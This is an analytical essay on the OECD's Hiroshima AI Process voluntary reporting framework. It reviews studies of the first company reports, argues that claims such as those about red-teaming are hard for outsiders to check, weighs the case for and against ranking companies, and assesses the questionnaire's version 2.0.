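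The earliest overview is the OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, a September 2025 analysis of the first 20 reports. According to the OECD's summary of its findings, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, organisations described several layers of protection: filtering training data, testing systems in secure environments, releasing them in stages and moderating their outputs. Many use red-teaming and AI tools to look for weaknesses. Developers of highly capable models had also set capability thresholds at which they add further safeguards.

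The analysis also found that larger technology firms had more advanced methods for assessing risks to society as a whole. Few organisations beyond some large firms used watermarks or similar technical markers. Companies that serve consumers published documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts, which the public seldom sees. Organisations often worked with academics and governments, but less often with civil society.

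The reports save researchers from having to piece these patterns together from each company's own documents. But the OECD's analysts relied on what companies wrote about themselves. The OECD (2025) announced in its press release that leading developers "are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure", but the evidence shows only that they report taking such steps. The less flattering findings, such as the limited use of watermarks, are easier to trust because companies have little reason to understate their efforts.

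In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, a comment for the news service MLex, Hersey (2025) noted that the reports varied widely and attributed this partly to the unstructured questionnaire. He also noted that companies often mentioned EU legislation as an influence on their governance. Some of the practices in these voluntary reports may therefore result more from binding law than from the Code.

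### What 24 reports leave out

Bogen and colleagues, mainly from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, published a broader study in January 2026. They read 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses, and interviewed designers of the framework, civil society representatives, and staff at major developers and deployers. Their close reading of the reports is stronger evidence than the survey. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group in this convenience sample, so the percentages may not hold for the wider AI community.

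The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Bogen and colleagues list Microsoft's as the longest. Anthropic's had 10 pages, while MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees, submitted 22. But length is a poor guide to substance. TELUS Digital's report had 43 pages, even though the company marked several sections as not applicable, saying it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

Differences in scope make the reports harder to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of specific models, and one wrote mainly about a model. Eight answered as developers, six as deployers and the rest in some other way. A reader looking at two companies' testing could easily compare one company's general policy with the other's treatment of a single product.

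Many answers were also hard to check. Most organisations did not clearly separate practices already in place from those they were planning or piloting. They described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates, benchmark scores or other figures. On privacy, they tended to mention policies without explaining, for example, how they remove personal details from training data.

Bogen and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the questions. Many took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer without explaining what it does. Some leading model developers also chose to give short answers and link to their own policies and technical documents, although they had the staff to write detailed answers. About a third of all reports relied heavily on links.

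It is reasonable for a company to link to a long safety document it has already published, since it would gain little by copying the text into a form. But the company can later change or delete the linked page, so a reader in 2027 may be unable to find out what it declared in 2025.

The study has disclosed ties to three companies that have submitted reports. Google, Microsoft and Amazon give Brookings unrestricted funding, and Joshua Meltzer, a co-author, had left Brookings for a policy job at Amazon Web Services by the time the study came out. Brookings says that donations did not influence the findings. These ties are a reason for some caution about the study's favourable conclusions, including its description of the framework as a "significant advancement", but they do little to explain why it criticises large developers for giving less detail than they could.

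Even a detailed policy is weak evidence of what a company does. In the December 2025 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute reported that its expert reviewers saw a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their actual safety practices. The reviewers said that basic elements such as independent oversight and measurable thresholds were missing. They also relied largely on public information, so they could notice missing safeguards more easily than they could observe daily work inside a company.

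### Checking an answer about red-teaming

In the first questionnaire, the OECD asked organisations to describe how they test whether a system is ready to leave development, and gave red-teaming as an example. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications summarised the answers in *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide for new participants. Many organisations wrote that they expose their systems to realistic attacks, and some wrote that they supplement human testers with AI tools.

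For example, a hypothetical company might answer that internal and external experts red-team its models before release and that it uses the results to improve its safeguards. This could all be true, but an outsider would need five more facts to check it.

| Fact | Typical answer | Answer an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| System | "Our models" | Version 3 of the company's chatbot, as planned for release |
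| Date | "Before release" | 2 to 27 March 2026 |
| Tester | "Internal and external experts" | A named outside laboratory, paid by the company |
| Measure | "Realistic attacks" | How many of 2,000 attempts produced working instructions for a cyberattack |
| Result | "Used to improve safeguards" | 46 attempts succeeded at first, and 4 after changes |

With the fuller answer, a journalist could ask the laboratory whether the test took place. A customer could compare the result with another developer's result from the same attempts. A year later, anyone could look for an equivalent test of version 4.

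Readers would still have some reason to doubt the result, because the laboratory depends on the company's fees and the company may have chosen attacks that its chatbot handles well. The Code also sets no standard for how many successful attacks are acceptable, so readers could still disagree about whether four in 2,000 is too many.

Companies have a legitimate reason to withhold some details, because a precise description of a successful attack could help criminals repeat it. But they could report all five facts without publishing the prompts that worked. The ministry's advice on this question covers test methods and who carries out the tests, but not dates or results, so a newcomer who follows it will probably write another typical answer.

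### Why companies object to ranking

Many companies value the reports for reasons that have little to do with being judged by outsiders. For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, a University of Tokyo working paper, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 participants. Seven of the companies were Japanese and four American, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The researchers mostly spoke to the people who had drafted the report, for 30 to 45 minutes and on condition of anonymity. They could not interview the other eight participants, among them Anthropic and all five with fewer than 250 employees, so the findings reflect the views of large companies.

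Interviewees had five audiences in mind: international bodies, governments, business partners, the general public and their own staff. Many also mentioned the internal benefits that Bogen and colleagues describe, especially better coordination between departments. Several participants reported similar benefits to the OECD.

These benefits are plausible, but there is little evidence for them. People who have spent weeks on a report have reason to consider it worthwhile, and Ema and colleagues do not identify any policy that a company changed as a result. Some companies mainly rearranged information they had already published, which probably taught them little.

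On 3 June 2025, the researchers presented evaluation criteria and a sample ranking at a meeting in Tokyo. Most of the interviewees attended, along with government officials and academics. Some participants objected strongly. The OECD likewise reported that participants opposed ranking because it could penalise honesty and deter organisations from taking part.

The objection has some force, because the fictional company that disclosed 46 successful attacks might look worse than a competitor that disclosed nothing. Ema and colleagues also warn of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people make it a target. If companies knew how an assessor awarded points, they might write for the assessor rather than for customers or the public. A single scale would also be unfair to a telephone operator that only uses AI and would have little to report on model training.

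Companies may also resist comparison because it would expose gaps in their practices, as Bogen and colleagues point out. Yet a company with excellent safeguards gains little reputation from its report if readers cannot distinguish it from a mediocre company. If the OECD compares companies strictly, it may therefore drive away volunteers with something to hide, but comparing them loosely gives the best performers less reason to join.

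Nobody has tested how many companies would leave. Anthropic reported again in 2026 after the Future of Life Institute publicly graded it, but it had received the highest grade, so its return is weak evidence of how a company graded near the bottom would react.

The dilemma is less severe if the OECD helps readers compare companies without ranking them. A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers needs to know who tested each product and what they found, but it doesn't need a ranking. The OECD could collect these facts in a common format without awarding scores. Others could still rank the companies, but they can already do that with the public reports, and better facts would make their rankings fairer.

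### Ways to make the reports easier to check

Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies disclose whether an independent auditor has examined any part of their report, who did so, when, and with what result. Readers could then see which companies had not commissioned an audit, though none would be required to. Disclosure would add little burden for companies that already use outside auditors, as some first-round participants do, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Companies would also have to state what the audit covered. Otherwise, a company could cite a certificate for its office network and give the impression that someone had checked its models.

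Ema and colleagues suggest keeping audits separate from the reporting framework, partly to protect its voluntary character. The two proposals are compatible, because an auditor could work under another scheme and the company could include the findings in its Hiroshima report.

Another option is to set a minimum that each answer must cover. For questions that attract vague replies, Bogen and colleagues suggest asking who has the authority to decide in high-risk situations, whether the board oversees risk, and whether safety teams are independent of product teams. Most large companies could answer these questions without revealing secrets. The researchers warn that too many such requirements could discourage smaller firms, and propose a lighter questionnaire for organisations with limited capacity. It would make sense to apply the strictest minimum to the companies developing the most advanced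 models, because they have the most staff and are the ones the G7 had in mind.

Common indicators, such as the share of major releases that outside experts tested, would make comparison even easier. They are also the remedy most vulnerable to Goodhart's law, because companies could raise the figure without testing more thoroughly. A company could reach 100 per cent by hiring a friendly consultant to run a brief test before each launch, unless the indicator came with a definition of an adequate test.

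Under peer review, participants or governments would examine one another's reports, much as OECD countries already review each other's policies. Reviewers could ask follow-up questions, which a questionnaire doesn't allow. Companies know the subject well, but competitors might go easy on each other or refuse to share sensitive information. A standing review council of outside experts would be more independent, though it would need funding, access to evidence and permission to publish critical findings. It could build on the OECD's right to request unpublished information.

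Audit disclosure and minimum requirements for answers are the most practical first steps, because the OECD could introduce both by changing the questionnaire, without creating a new body or ranking companies.

### The Hiroshima brand

For now, the most visible reward for reporting is being listed under the Hiroshima AI Process brand. The OECD describes the brand as "a global commitment to transparency, accountability, and trustworthy practices", but under its rules a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certification.

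Both statements can be true, since a company may be committed to transparency without having good safeguards. But a customer who sees only the logo could easily mistake it for a seal of approval. Ema and colleagues proposed allowing participants to use the logo under certain conditions, to raise awareness of the framework. This would make reporting more attractive but increase the risk of confusion, unless companies had to provide something in return that others could check.

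The OECD can remove a company that acts out of line with its own report, but this power works poorly against vague answers because outsiders can show a breach only if the answers are specific. A single untested release would contradict a company's statement that a named laboratory tests every major release, but it would be hard to hold against a statement that the company tests "as appropriate". The most candid companies therefore face the greatest risk of removal. Laws against misleading customers or investors may also apply to false statements in a report, but vague claims are hard to prove false under those laws too.

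### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD revised the questionnaire after a pilot with organisations from seven countries (OECD, 2026). The *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has 31 numbered questions, many with several parts. Organisations first state whether they develop models, develop applications or deploy AI, and may choose more than one role. The OECD then indicates which questions suit each role. This largely removes the earlier uncertainty about whose perspective organisations should answer from.

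Many questions now have boxes to tick as well as space for text, so readers can see more quickly which companies claim a given practice. The OECD said at the launch that participants provide "comparable information". That is truer than before, but a tick can leave out as much detail as a vague sentence. The fictional developer from the discussion of action 1, which had two employees and a freelance consultant test its chatbot for three afternoons, could tick "internal red teaming" and probably also "independent third-party red teaming", just like a company that had given specialists two months.

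In a later and more revealing question, the OECD asks whether an organisation's public documents include a summary of red-teaming results, and requests links. A company that has published nothing would have to leave the box empty or make a false statement. However, the question covers "any of your AI products", so a company could tick the box if it had published a summary for only one product.

Version 2.0 also covers some of the minimum answers that Bogen and colleagues wanted. The OECD now asks who decides whether to deploy a system, what evidence they need, and whether the board of directors helps oversee risk. It does not ask whether safety teams are independent of product teams. New questions on AI agents cover limits on what an agent may do, human approval of sensitive actions, and the ability to interrupt an agent.

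Other criticisms remain largely unanswered. Throughout the form, organisations can name the metrics they use, but the OECD does not require them to give the values. It invites them to distinguish planned measures from existing ones when they explain how users learn that they are dealing with AI, but does not do so generally. The form also has no field for stating whether an auditor has checked the answers. It would therefore still not require the red-teaming example to include a date, measure or result.

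By early December 2026 the OECD had published two articles on the new reports, *Inside AI risk management* and *Governing agentic AI*, but apparently not the full review of those received by 1 September. That review may not clearly show whether companies have improved since 2025, because the OECD kept the same seven sections but changed many of the questions and replaced much of the free text with tick-boxes. A practice that appears only in a company's second report may be new, or the company may not have thought to mention it in the first.
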